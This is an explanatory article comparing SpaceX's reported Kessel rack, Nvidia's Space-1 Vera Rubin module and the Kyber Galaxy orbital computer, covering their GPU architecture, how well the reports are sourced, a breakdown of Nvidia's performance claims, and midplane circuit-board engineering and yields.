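# SpaceX's Kessel rack and Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module

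## Three Nvidia-based computers for orbit and what is known of each

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that carries the kind of processors used in AI data centers on the ground and runs AI software on them. In 2026 three designs for the computer inside such a satellite became public, and all three use chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. Nvidia announced a module named Space-1 Vera Rubin in March. In November SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that SpaceX was developing its own cabinet-sized computer, code-named Kessel. On 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital computer it is designing with SpaceX.

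Nvidia and SpaceX are now openly designing a computer together, Kyber Galaxy, with as many processors as Kessel would have. That makes it hard to see Kessel simply as a sign that SpaceX, a very large buyer of Nvidia's chips, was becoming a competitor. This was the natural guess before December, because Nvidia already had a product for orbit, Space-1, and SpaceX was apparently designing its own machine anyway. Two questions remain: how the three designs relate, and why SpaceX would take on more of the hardware work while staying with Nvidia's chips.

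SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and one of Nvidia's largest customers, in a $1.25 trillion deal in February 2026, according to Dataconomy. Nvidia calls that business SpaceXAI in its later announcements.

### From chip to rack

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs programs, moves data and coordinates the other parts. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is more specialized and applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, very fast. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but running a neural network is similar work because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In a data center, these chips sit on circuit boards inside trays (flat metal drawers), which slide into a rack, a steel cabinet somewhat taller than a person.

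Vera Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation of data-center chips, with Vera as the CPU and Rubin as the GPU. Nvidia's standard rack for them is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Kyber Galaxy is a reworking of that rack's layout, and Kessel reportedly is too.

The most thorough public description comes from SemiAnalysis, where Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, went through the rack board by board. One board holds two Rubin GPU packages and one Vera CPU. Two such boards go into a compute tray, which makes four GPUs and two CPUs per tray, and eighteen compute trays bring the rack to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold no GPUs at all. These are the switch trays, with four switch chips in each, and the main job of a switch chip is to pass data from one GPU to another. Copper cables at the back of the rack join the compute trays to the switch trays. (Nvidia advertises "cable-free" trays, but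 that describes the inside of a tray, where the boards now plug straight into one another. The cables between trays remain, and it is these that SpaceX reportedly wants to replace with a circuit board.)

A GPU package is the finished component, ready to mount on a board. A Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of memory. For a while Nvidia counted pieces of silicon instead of packages, so articles from 2025 often call the same rack NVL144. Nvidia has since gone back and changed the name in its own blog.

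### Why 72 GPUs work as one machine

The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's product page for the rack. A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, fills about 500 gigabytes even at a compact four bits per parameter, and it needs more memory for working space. It therefore needs at least two GPUs, and in practice it runs on many more.

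The design of current models adds to the traffic. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). Operators spread the experts over different GPUs, so data must cross between GPUs for every token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, this is why such models need so much bandwidth between processors.

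NVLink is Nvidia's connection for that traffic. Nvidia lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU on its product page, and 216 terabytes per second for the whole rack of 72 GPUs. In January it had announced 3.6 and 260, and those older numbers still appear in the press. The ordinary network that leads out of the rack carries 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU, nearly seven times less. A model that stays inside one rack therefore runs on something close to a single computer. Chu and colleagues describe the rack as "a single distributed accelerator". A model that needs a second rack must use the slower network for part of its work.

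By the same arithmetic, one satellite with 72 linked GPUs is not equivalent to eighteen satellites with four GPUs each unless the links between the satellites could match NVLink.

### What the computers would do in orbit

Nvidia gives two purposes for orbital data centers, which call for different machines. One is to process what satellites observe. According to Nvidia's *Space Computing*, cameras and radars in orbit collect more data than operators can practically send down. A satellite that analyzes its own images can transmit only the result, such as the location of a wildfire. Nvidia claims that this cuts the wait for an answer from hours to minutes.

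The more ambitious purpose, which has little to do with observing the Earth, is to have AI models in orbit answer requests from users on the ground, as data centers on Earth do now. This work is called inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. In its December announcement, Nvidia argued that demand for inference is growing as AI agents use more tokens, and that space has abundant sunlight for power and allows cooling by radiation. In the same release, Musk called space the "most economically compelling place to put compute". That is a forecast from the head of a company that sells launches, and Musk also said it depends on full reuse of SpaceX's Starship rocket.

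The computers' sizes roughly match their purposes, though this is an inference and not something Nvidia has stated. A slide in StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) shows that the Space-1 module Nvidia presented in March had four GPUs, which is plenty for sifting images. The 72-GPU rack is meant for serving the largest models to many users on Earth.

Dataconomy reports that in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for approval to launch a million satellites for AI data centers. Scientists objected, citing light pollution and orbital debris. Google had announced its own study of computing in space, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025.

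### The order of events

- 16 March 2026: At GTC, its conference in San Jose, Nvidia (2026) announces the Space-1 module. It names six space companies that use its computing platforms. SpaceX is not one of them.
- 4 August: SpaceX announces that it is designing the computing payload of a satellite called Starmind AI1 with Nvidia, as Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit* recounts. Starmind is SpaceX's planned constellation of data-center satellites, and AI1 is its first design. Musk adds that SpaceX will use Nvidia's GPUs exclusively and will launch an optimized NVL72 the next year, according to Shilov (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*.
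- 24 August: Nvidia (2026) confirms that the first Starmind satellite will use an optimized version of the NVL72. A post of the same day gives the fourth quarter of 2027 for the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*.
- About 11 November: SemiAnalysis describes Kessel in a post on the social network X. It was the morning of the 11th in Beijing and still the 10th in the United States.
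- 1 December: Nvidia announces Kyber Galaxy at a GTC event in Washington.

When SemiAnalysis wrote about Kessel in November, SpaceX and Nvidia had been saying since August that they were adapting the 72-GPU rack for orbit together. Comparing Kessel only with Space-1, the smaller and earlier product, meant comparing SpaceX's plans with something it had never said it would buy.

Kyber Galaxy is a version of the NVL72 for space. Despite its name, it is not a Kyber rack, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) explains. Kyber is a larger rack that Nvidia plans for data centers on the ground, with twice as many GPU packages as the NVL72.

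### How firm the evidence is

For Space-1 and Kyber Galaxy the companies themselves are the source. That settles that the plans exist, and not a great deal more.

In March, Nvidia said only that Space-1 would be "available at a later date". Its web page on space computing still listed the module on 1 November. By 2 December, Nvidia had rewritten the page around Kyber Galaxy and removed the name Space-1 without explanation. Nvidia may have dropped the module, renamed it or made it part of the newer product, but the change to the page doesn't show which.

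Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) reports that six companies are "understood to have already deployed the platform". This can hardly be true, because Nvidia was not yet offering the Space-1 module. The error probably comes from Nvidia's release, which lists six companies that use its computing platforms in general. In the release, the heads of two of them, Kepler Communications and Sophia Space, mention Jetson Orin, a much smaller Nvidia computer that was already on sale.

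The evidence for Kyber Galaxy is somewhat stronger, because Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, and Musk each say in the release that the two companies are designing it jointly. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no power draw, no price and no launch date more specific than 2027. The missing power figure matters most, because a satellite would have to generate all the power its computer draws and then get rid of it as heat. The ground rack is rated at 156 to 227 kilowatts.

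Everything public about Kessel goes back to a SemiAnalysis post. The fullest account of the post is in Chinese, IT之家's *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), and the main one in English is Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. A Russian version, ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72*, retells the Tom's Hardware article. Because all three articles rely on the same post, they don't independently confirm its claims.

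The reports agree that Kessel would keep the NVL72's 72 GPU packages, 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, rearrange the trays around a central circuit board, and let SpaceX buy the chips from Nvidia and choose more of the other parts itself. IT之家 also says SpaceX means to use the rack both on the ground and in orbit, though the Tom's Hardware headline is about data centers in space. If that is right, Kessel is not only a space computer, and some of SpaceX's reasons for building it may have nothing to do with orbit.

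The SemiAnalysis post is only one source, but it is worth taking seriously. SemiAnalysis sells a component-by-component cost model of the NVL72, so it follows the suppliers who would be asked to make Kessel's parts. Its post gave details, down to the grade of board material, that a supplier would know and that later events could prove wrong. But a supplier sees a design at one moment, and SpaceX could have changed or shelved Kessel since. SemiAnalysis itself was unsure whether the difficulties of manufacturing the design would be overcome.

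Neither IT之家 nor ServerNews carries any confirmation or denial from SpaceX or Nvidia. Musk does sometimes deny reports about SpaceX's hardware. Digital Citizen's *Elon Musk Denies Report of a $52 Billion SpaceX Order* reports that in July 2026 he denied that the company had ordered about 13,000 Nvidia racks, with Foxconn as a manufacturer. But the lack of a denial is weak evidence at best for the Kessel story. The August announcements come closest to company support for it, but they establish only that SpaceX and Nvidia were working on a 72-GPU system for space. They do not mention a separate SpaceX rack for use on the ground.

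There is no sign that any of the three has flown, though smaller Nvidia computers have. Nvidia's space page, for example, lists a "flight-proven" satellite computer from EDGX with a Jetson Orin processor. Nvidia's announcement and the latest press account, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026), both still give 2027 as the date for the 72-GPU system.

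## Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, introduced the Space-1 Vera Rubin module in the GTC keynote on 16 March 2026. The module is a computer for satellites, with Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs joined by a fast connection. According to Nvidia, it will let a spacecraft run large language models, the type of model behind chatbots, and process data from its own instruments as it arrives.

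Two smaller Nvidia computers for spacecraft were already on sale. Jetson Orin fits into very small satellites, where it processes camera images, navigation data and sensor readings. IGX Thor is an industrial computer for missions where a fault would have serious consequences. It supports functional safety (a failure should not lead to a dangerous action) and secure boot (the machine starts only software that its owner has approved). Nvidia also included a ground-based GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which searches archives of satellite images.

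Nvidia meant Space-1 to be far more powerful than either of the small computers, but it was not ready. In November, Nvidia still described Jetson Orin and IGX Thor on its website as the leading hardware for orbital computing "today".

### What Nvidia specified

Nvidia's March release on the Space-1 Vera Rubin module did not give the number of chips, power draw, mass or price, or explain how the module would shed heat or withstand radiation. It said that Nvidia had engineered its space products for places where size, weight and power are limited, but gave no figures. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) noted the same day how little information there was.

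At least one of the gaps existed because the engineering was unfinished. The Jerusalem Post reports that Huang said Nvidia and its partners still had to work out cooling in a vacuum, because "in space, there's no convection, there's just radiation". ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers* says Nvidia "is developing" the module, and Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* notes that nobody could buy it yet.

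Trade reporters inferred the number of chips themselves and reached different results. SiliconANGLE started from Nvidia's standard building block, which joins two Rubin GPUs to one Vera CPU. Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) instead lists six kinds of chip, including two switch chips for data-center networks. Those six kinds make up the whole Vera Rubin platform on the ground, and nothing in Nvidia's release suggests that the module contains them all. The slide that StorageReview published, which shows four GPUs, is better evidence because it comes from Nvidia's own presentation. It also fits SiliconANGLE's account, since two standard blocks contain four GPUs and two CPUs.

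Nvidia sells that combination for data centers on the ground as the Vera Rubin NVL4. According to a June 2026 Nvidia datasheet, a bridge connects the four GPUs directly, without switch trays, and they have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. If Space-1 has the same memory, a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter would fill a little under half of it. The promise of running large language models on a satellite is therefore plausible as far as memory is concerned, though the satellite could serve far fewer users at once than a full rack.

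### What became of the module

Nvidia does not appear to have published a specification for Space-1 or announced a shipment between March and December. The November version of its web page listed the module as one of four products for space, and the only number it gave for the module was a performance ratio.

On the replacement page, Nvidia offers Kyber Galaxy with "NVL72- and Vera Rubin NVL4-class performance". The NVL4 has four GPUs, as the Space-1 module did on the slide. The most likely explanation is that the module has become the small version of Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and the main evidence is the matching GPU count. Nvidia could also have abandoned the March design and started another of the same size.

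### The claim of 25 times an H100

Nvidia says the Rubin GPU delivers "up to 25x more AI compute for space-based inferencing" than the H100, a data-center GPU from 2022. This is the only performance figure Nvidia gives for the module. It compares single GPUs, although headlines often applied it to the whole module. By the same measure, a module with four GPUs would have up to 100 times the computing power of one H100.

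Nvidia did not show how it arrived at 25, but the figure can be reconstructed from its published peak speeds. Chipmakers measure peak speed in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process, so the same GPU has a much higher peak with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Sparsity raises the peak further by letting the chip skip some multiplications by zero, provided that the model has enough zeros in suitable places. On the H100, this doubles the standard rate, according to Nvidia's technical account of the chip.

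The table compares Rubin with the H100, using the figures Nvidia listed for Rubin in November 2026 and its figures for the fastest server version of the H100.

| Comparison, per GPU | Rubin | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity against 8-bit without | 50 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 25 |
| 4-bit against 8-bit, both without sparsity | 35 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 18 |
| 4-bit against 8-bit, both with sparsity | 50 petaflops | 3.96 petaflops | 13 |
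| 8-bit, both without sparsity | 17.5 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 9 |
| 16-bit, both without sparsity | 4 petaflops | 0.99 petaflops | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 6 |

Of these, only the first gives 25. It sets Rubin's smallest number format, with sparsity, against a larger format on the H100 without it. (The H100 also reaches 1.98 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, so Nvidia may have used that figure instead. The formats are then even further apart.)

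Comparing different formats can be justified, because the H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic and a customer who converts a model to four bits does gain the extra speed. Counting sparsity for only one chip is harder to justify. Nvidia could answer that Rubin compresses data in hardware as it runs and preserves accuracy, which would make its higher figure easier to reach than the H100's. Even so, 25 is the top of a range that starts at about 4, and the ratio a customer gets depends on the model.

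Peak arithmetic speed is also often the wrong thing to measure. To produce each token, the GPU must read the language model's active parameters from memory. When it serves only a few requests at a time, it spends much of its time waiting for those parameters, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read them, rather than on faster arithmetic. Rubin has about a sixfold advantage in bandwidth. Nvidia lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin from 22 terabytes per second in the June datasheet to 19.2 in November.

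The same datasheet has a more realistic comparison, based on work a customer might do. Nvidia projects that an NVL4 will run Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, up to 8 times faster than four of its older Grace Hopper units. That gain is about a third of the advertised one. Each Grace Hopper unit has one GPU of the H100's generation, so both sides have four GPUs. Rubin again uses its 4-bit format. This is still the seller's projection, and it covers only one fairly old model.

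For a satellite with a fixed supply of power, performance per watt is what matters. In its projections, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU and 700 for each of the older ones. Per watt, the 25-fold advantage therefore shrinks to about 10-fold, and the ninefold advantage in 8-bit arithmetic to a little over threefold. Those are still large improvements for hardware four years newer.

None of these numbers was measured in space. Although Nvidia refers to "space-based inferencing", the ratio of 25 follows from the specifications of the ordinary ground chip running at full speed. If the satellite's power supply or cooling forces the GPU to run slower, the ratio falls. Time spent recovering from radiation errors would reduce the computer's useful output further.

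### Who wanted it

Nvidia named six companies in March, and their plans had little in common.

- Aetherflux is developing solar power and computing in orbit. Its founder, Baiju Bhatt, said that Space-1 would allow spacecraft to operate autonomously and would make it possible to expand AI infrastructure in space.
- Starcloud is building orbital data centers and wants customers to train models there as well as run them. It has the most ambitious plan of the six for computing in orbit.
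- Planet photographs the Earth every day and wants to turn its images into usable information in nearly real time. It mentioned Nvidia's CorrDiff models and processing both in space and on the ground.
- Kepler Communications runs a data network in space and uses Jetson Orin on its satellites to manage and route traffic.
- Sophia Space is designing passively cooled computers on which customers can run their own software in orbit. It, too, named Jetson Orin.
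- Axiom Space was on the list, but the release contains no statement from it.

Bhatt's is the only statement that mentions Space-1 by name. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) stays close to the release and reports only that the companies are "working with Nvidia". Other reports went further, including Moss's *Nvidia unveils Space-1 Vera Rubin for orbital data centers* in DatacenterDynamics, whose subheading states that all six companies will use the module. Nvidia had not said so, and the Kepler and Sophia Space statements point to a different product.

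Tom's Hardware mistakenly reported that the six had already deployed the platform, though the claim would have been partly right about older Nvidia hardware. Besides the Jetson computers, an H100 had gone into orbit on a test satellite the previous November, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. Bisnow notes that the H100 was an ordinary data-center chip, whereas in March Nvidia was planning products specifically for orbit.

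By November Nvidia had added Firefly Aerospace, Muon Space and Vast to its list of partners, and Aetherflux appeared under its new name, Cowboy Space Corporation. Neither this list nor the earlier one is evidence that any partner ordered the module. Nvidia has published no sales of it, and a satellite maker would have had trouble committing to buy one without a price or a power figure.

### A component or a whole satellite

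Nvidia's Jetson computers show how a module can reach many different spacecraft. Nvidia makes the small computer, and other firms turn it into equipment for satellites. Aitech builds it into a computer for low Earth orbit. EIZO and WOLF mount Jetson hardware on 3U VPX cards, a standard size of rugged circuit board. Aethero's version powers the Altus constellation. Satellite makers choose whichever product suits their design, so Nvidia doesn't need to know much about the spacecraft.

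Space-1 looked like an attempt to extend this arrangement to data-center chips. A company like Starcloud could decide how many modules to put in a satellite and how to cool them, and it could start with one and build something larger later. The module would not have suited everyone on Nvidia's list, though. At the 1,800 watts per GPU that Nvidia assumes on the ground, four GPUs alone would draw 7.2 kilowatts, far too much for the very small satellites that carry a Jetson.

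A 72-GPU rack gives engineers much less freedom, because they cannot add it to a spacecraft designed for something else. It needs so much electricity and gives off so much heat that it determines the size of the solar panels and radiators, which make up much of the satellite. Its trays must also stay close together, because the NVLink connections between them work only over short distances. When Nvidia confirmed in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted NVL72, it listed power, heat, bandwidth, reliability and physical integration as constraints that differ sharply from those of a normal data center; nearly all of them involve the spacecraft as much as the computer.

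The two products therefore suit different customers. Nvidia can design a module once and sell it to companies that build very different satellites. A rack's buyer must be prepared to design a satellite around it and launch something that large. SpaceX makes its own satellites and rockets, so it can change them together with the rack. A four-GPU module would have been more practical for most of the companies on Nvidia's March list.

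## How Kessel replaces cables with a circuit board

Kessel would reportedly differ from the standard NVL72 mainly by connecting its trays with one large circuit board instead of copper cables. Nvidia chose the same kind of board for its Kyber rack, which has reportedly been delayed by more than a year because the board is hard to make.

### From one GPU to another

In an NVL72, a GPU in the top compute tray has no direct connection to a GPU in the bottom one. Data going from the first to the second travels along traces, the thin copper lines in a circuit board, to a connector at the back of the top tray. When a technician slides the tray into the rack, this connector plugs into a cable cartridge, which is a block of copper cables. A cable in the cartridge carries the data to one of the nine switch trays, where a switch chip reads the destination and sends the data through another cable to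 the bottom tray.

Every GPU connects to every switch chip, so data never has to pass through more than one switch chip. High-speed signals travel on pairs of wires with opposite voltages, so that interference that hits both wires equally cancels out. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, count 72 pairs for each GPU in Kyber, with each pair carrying 200 gigabits per second in each direction. That adds up to the 3.6 terabytes per second that Nvidia first announced for Rubin, so the NVL72 presumably needs 72 pairs per GPU too. For 72 GPUs this makes 5,184 pairs, with two pairs running from every GPU to each of the 36 switch chips.

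In Kessel, data would take the same route but pass through a central circuit board, called a midplane, instead of cables. IT之家 reports that the compute trays and switch trays would sit back to back, with the board between them. Compute trays plug into one face of the board and switch trays into the other. A signal from the first GPU enters the board through a connector, runs along a trace inside it and comes out on the far side, where a switch chip sends it back through the board to the second GPU. The midplane is passive, meaning it contains copper and insulation but no chips, so it can't amplify a weak signal or choose where data goes.

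Kessel may still have some cable inside its trays. In Kyber, the switch chips sit too far from the midplane for ordinary traces, so Nvidia connects the two with short "flyover" cables that run above the tray's circuit board, as Patel and colleagues describe. None of the accounts of Kessel mentions whether its switch trays would need them.

### Why the board needs so many layers

Two traces on the same layer of a circuit board cannot cross without touching, so designers put crossing traces on different layers and connect the layers with vias, which are small holes lined with copper. In a midplane, almost every trace has to cross many others, because each compute tray connects to all nine switch trays and those connections spread across the whole board.

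Some layers can't carry signals, because engineers put sheets of grounded copper between the signal layers to keep signals from leaking between them. If half of Kessel's reported 84 layers were such sheets, the other 42 would have to carry about 120 pairs each. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has published how many of the layers carry signals.

The number of layers the board needs depends partly on the direction of the trays. If the compute trays stood upright and the switch trays lay flat, each compute tray would cross each switch tray at one spot, and the connection could go almost straight through the board there. Some machines omit the board and plug the trays directly into one another, although Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* notes that this makes cooling and access harder. Glenn Lockwood, who photographed the first Kyber prototype at GTC in 2025, found that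 both kinds of tray stood upright, even though Nvidia calls Kyber's midplane an "orthogonal backplane" and several press accounts describe the trays as being at right angles. When both kinds are upright, the lines have to run sideways inside the board to reach the right switch, which takes many more layers. The accounts of Kessel do not give the direction of its trays, but a count of 84 layers suggests a lot of sideways wiring.

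For comparison, high-end server motherboards have 15 to 20 layers, according to ServerNews. A typical backplane, which does the same job as a midplane but sits at the back of the machine, has 20 to 40, according to RF Essentials.

### How copper and laminate weaken a signal

A line running at 200 gigabits per second usually carries two bits in each pulse, so it sends 100 billion pulses per second. The signal then contains frequencies up to about 50 gigahertz, where a few tens of centimeters of circuit board can absorb most of its power.

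Part of the loss occurs in the copper. Fast-changing current concentrates near the surface of a conductor, which is known as the skin effect. At 50 gigahertz, it flows mostly within about 0.3 micrometers of the surface. Small bumps there lengthen the current's path and waste energy, according to 钛媒体's *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产*, a Chinese survey of the circuit-board industry. Board makers therefore use extremely smooth copper foil.

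The insulation between the board's copper layers, made of glass cloth and resin, also absorbs power. The signal's electric field passes through it and reverses billions of times per second, and each reversal turns a little of the signal's energy into heat. If a via's hole continues below the layer where the signal leaves it, the unused stub reflects some of the signal back, so manufacturers drill the stubs out. Thicker boards can have longer stubs.

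Engineers measure signal loss in decibels. A loss of 3 decibels halves the power, and the losses along a path add up, so if 10 centimeters of trace loses 3 decibels, 20 centimeters loses 6 and leaves a quarter of the power. RF Essentials gives a loss budget of 30 to 35 decibels for an entire connection at 56 gigabits per second, which means the receiver can still read a signal when only a thousandth of its power arrives, or even less. That budget has to cover the traces in both trays, the connectors and the midplane.

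Designers turned to cables because of such losses. According to Connector Supplier, they had earlier moved the backplane to the middle of the machine to shorten the traces, but even short traces weakened fast signals too much. A Kessel midplane would return to that older arrangement at much higher speeds. Optical fiber would avoid this problem. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, puts its reach at about a kilometer, compared with a meter for copper. Madhavan's slides come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links. However, SemiAnalysis doesn't expect Nvidia to have a production-ready switch with built-in optics until the generation after Rubin.

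The remaining option is a better laminate. Ordinary laminate, FR-4, supports only about 5 gigabits per second per line, according to LCSC's *Backplane PCB Design*. The industry grades low-loss materials with an M and a number, and a higher number means less loss. An M9-class board has very smooth foil and uses quartz glass instead of ordinary glass cloth, according to I-Connect007.

A lower-loss laminate also lets the designer use fewer layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal can lose at most 12 decibels in the midplane and that the laminate loses 0.3 decibels per centimeter. The longest possible trace is then 40 centimeters. A laminate that loses only 0.24 raises the limit to 50, and the designer can use the extra 10 centimeters to route a line around an obstacle instead of moving it to another layer. Alternatively, the designer can make the traces narrower, which loses more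 power but fits more of them on each layer. According to SemiAnalysis's post, Kessel's midplane would have fewer layers than Kyber's, which makes it easier to manufacture, but it would need M10 laminate where Kyber's uses M9.

M10 was not an established product in mid-2026. *PCB/CCL Update* (车, 2026), a note for the investment bank Jefferies, listed both M9 and M10 among the materials still in research and development for Kyber's board in June. SpaceX could therefore be one of the first companies to use M10 in a board this complex.

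### Kyber's design, and why it has both 144 and 576 GPUs

Nvidia designed the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, the successor to the Rubin GPU. Its compute trays stand upright, side by side. In the version Nvidia showed in March 2026, each tray holds four GPU packages and two CPUs. The rack has 36 compute trays in two groups of 18, and Patel and colleagues report that each group has its own midplane. Twelve switch trays behind the compute trays connect the two groups.

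Like Kessel, one of those groups has 18 compute trays, 72 GPU packages, 36 CPUs and a midplane. This similarity supports SemiAnalysis's description of Kessel as a "mini Kyber", by which it meant that NVLink would join fewer GPUs and that the rack could work in orbit as well as on the ground. The chips differ, since Kessel would use the ordinary Rubin.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Kessel, as reported | Kyber, as shown in March 2026 |
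|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Connection between trays | Cable cartridges | One midplane | Two midplanes |
| Midplane layers | None | 84 | 156, or 78 in some accounts |
| Midplane laminate | None | M10 | M9 |

Press reports often list Kyber with 576 GPUs instead of 144. The larger number comes from how Nvidia used to count GPUs, by pieces of silicon, or dies, instead of packages. Nvidia designed Rubin Ultra with four compute dies per package, so 144 packages contain 576 dies, as Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. In October 2025 Nvidia still wrote that Kyber "connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs".

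Kyber has twice as many GPU packages as Kessel. *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (马, 2026) gives 72 GPUs for Kessel and 576 for Kyber, eight times as many, which makes Kessel look far smaller than it is because the two figures count GPUs differently.

The number 576 is also out of date. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia reportedly cut Rubin Ultra to two compute dies per package, which would leave 288 dies in a rack of 144 packages. Wccftech's *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra reportedly scaled back to dual die design* relays a different version, in which Nvidia would compensate by placing more of the smaller packages on each board. Nvidia now uses the name NVL576 for another system, which links eight racks of the current NVL72 type and has 576 packages.

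### 84 layers against 156, or against 78

According to SemiAnalysis's November post, Kyber's midplane has 156 layers, so Kessel's 84 would be a little over half that. In July, however, the usual figure for Kyber was 78. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) took that figure from trade analyses, which described three 26-layer sections pressed together into one board of nearly a square meter. 龙 describes the same construction in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*.

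None of these accounts explains why the two numbers differ, but 156 is twice 78, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nvidia may now plan to join two 78-layer boards into a single thicker one, or somebody may have added up the layers of the rack's two midplanes. The design may also have changed, since it was still open in the middle of the year. An investment note on Sina mentions candidates that combined 78-layer and 108-layer structures, with a decision due in July.

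If 156 is the total for two boards, Kessel's midplane would have slightly more layers than each of Kyber's, and its supposed manufacturing advantage would mostly disappear. The wiring partly supports this reading, since each Kyber midplane serves 72 GPUs with 72 pairs each, or 5,184 pairs, the same number Kessel's board would presumably carry. But the Chinese and Russian reports all treat 156 as the count for one board, and SemiAnalysis, which knows both designs better than anyone else writing about them, says the lower number helps manufacturing. The claim that Kessel halves the layers is plausible, but it rests on a post on X and needs a better source.

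Manufacturers can make an 84-layer board. The Japanese company OKI makes a 124-layer board for machines that test memory chips, and 钛媒体 reports that the Chinese manufacturer 胜宏科技 can make boards of more than 100 layers. A single 156-layer board would be harder to make. I-Connect007's *OKI Develops 180-Layer, 15 mm PCB for AI Semiconductor Test Equipment* (2026) reports that OKI regarded 124 layers as the practical limit for one board and reached 180 only by stacking three finished 60-layer boards and joining them with conductive paste.

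OKI's boards are not a close match for Kessel's, though. The 124-layer board uses an older laminate, and *OKI Launches 124-Layer Circuit Board Technology* (Shaughnessy, 2025) reports that OKI's representatives said customers who want thousands of cheap boards quickly should look elsewhere. A company that fills data centers and satellites with racks would need many boards.

### What the number of layers does to yield

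Yield, the share of finished boards that work, falls as layers are added. Suppose that each layer comes out good 99.5% of the time, that layers fail independently, and that one bad layer ruins the board. The share of good boards is then 0.995 raised to the power of the number of layers. The table gives the yield for several boards, and for a worse and a better manufacturer. The percentages per layer are invented for illustration.

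| Layers | 99% good per layer | 99.5% good per layer | 99.9% good per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (server motherboard) | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 78 | 46% | 68% | 92% |
| 84 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 156 | 21% | 46% | 86% |

At a yield of 99.5% per layer, a manufacturer has to make about 1.5 boards for every good one with 84 layers, and about 2.2 for every good one with 156. Each larger board also uses nearly twice as much material, so the laminate costs about 2.7 times as much per good board, before any difference in price between M9 and M10. At 99.9%, the number of layers has little effect on yield, so improving the manufacturing process can help more than removing layers.

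The assumed per-layer yield of 99.5% is close to reality. OKI told Shaughnessy that its 124-layer board had a yield of 60 to 70% at the beginning, which corresponds to 99.6 or 99.7% per layer in this model.

Real boards differ from the model in several ways, some of which make the problem worse. The layers are not independent, because they must all line up before the stack is drilled. Laminate expands and shrinks under heat and pressure, which shifts the alignment more on a large board than on a small one. A large board also has more area for defects. Deep, narrow holes are hard to drill and to coat evenly with copper. All About Circuits lists flowing resin, collapsing vias and misalignment as the problems that usually stop manufacturers well before 100 layers. A board can also pass a simple electrical test but still lose too much signal at full speed. Kyber's traces reportedly must stay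 within 5% of their intended impedance, the electrical property that must remain constant along a line to prevent signal reflections.

Inspection and repair reduce the number of scrapped boards. Manufacturers can check the inner layers before pressing them together and throw out a bad layer instead of a whole board. They can also build the board in sections. If each layer has a 99.5% chance of being good, a company that tested 26-layer sections before joining them would scrap 12% of the sections, rather than 32% of its finished 78-layer boards. Joining the sections then becomes the difficult step.

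### Kyber's delay

Nvidia began promoting the midplane in March 2025, when it said the board in its first Kyber prototype saved two miles of copper cable. A year later, Jensen Huang held up a midplane on stage at GTC. But by 22 June 2026, 车 had warned Jefferies' clients that problems with the connections inside the rack might delay the board, and had estimated what a delay would cost the suppliers of circuit boards and laminates.

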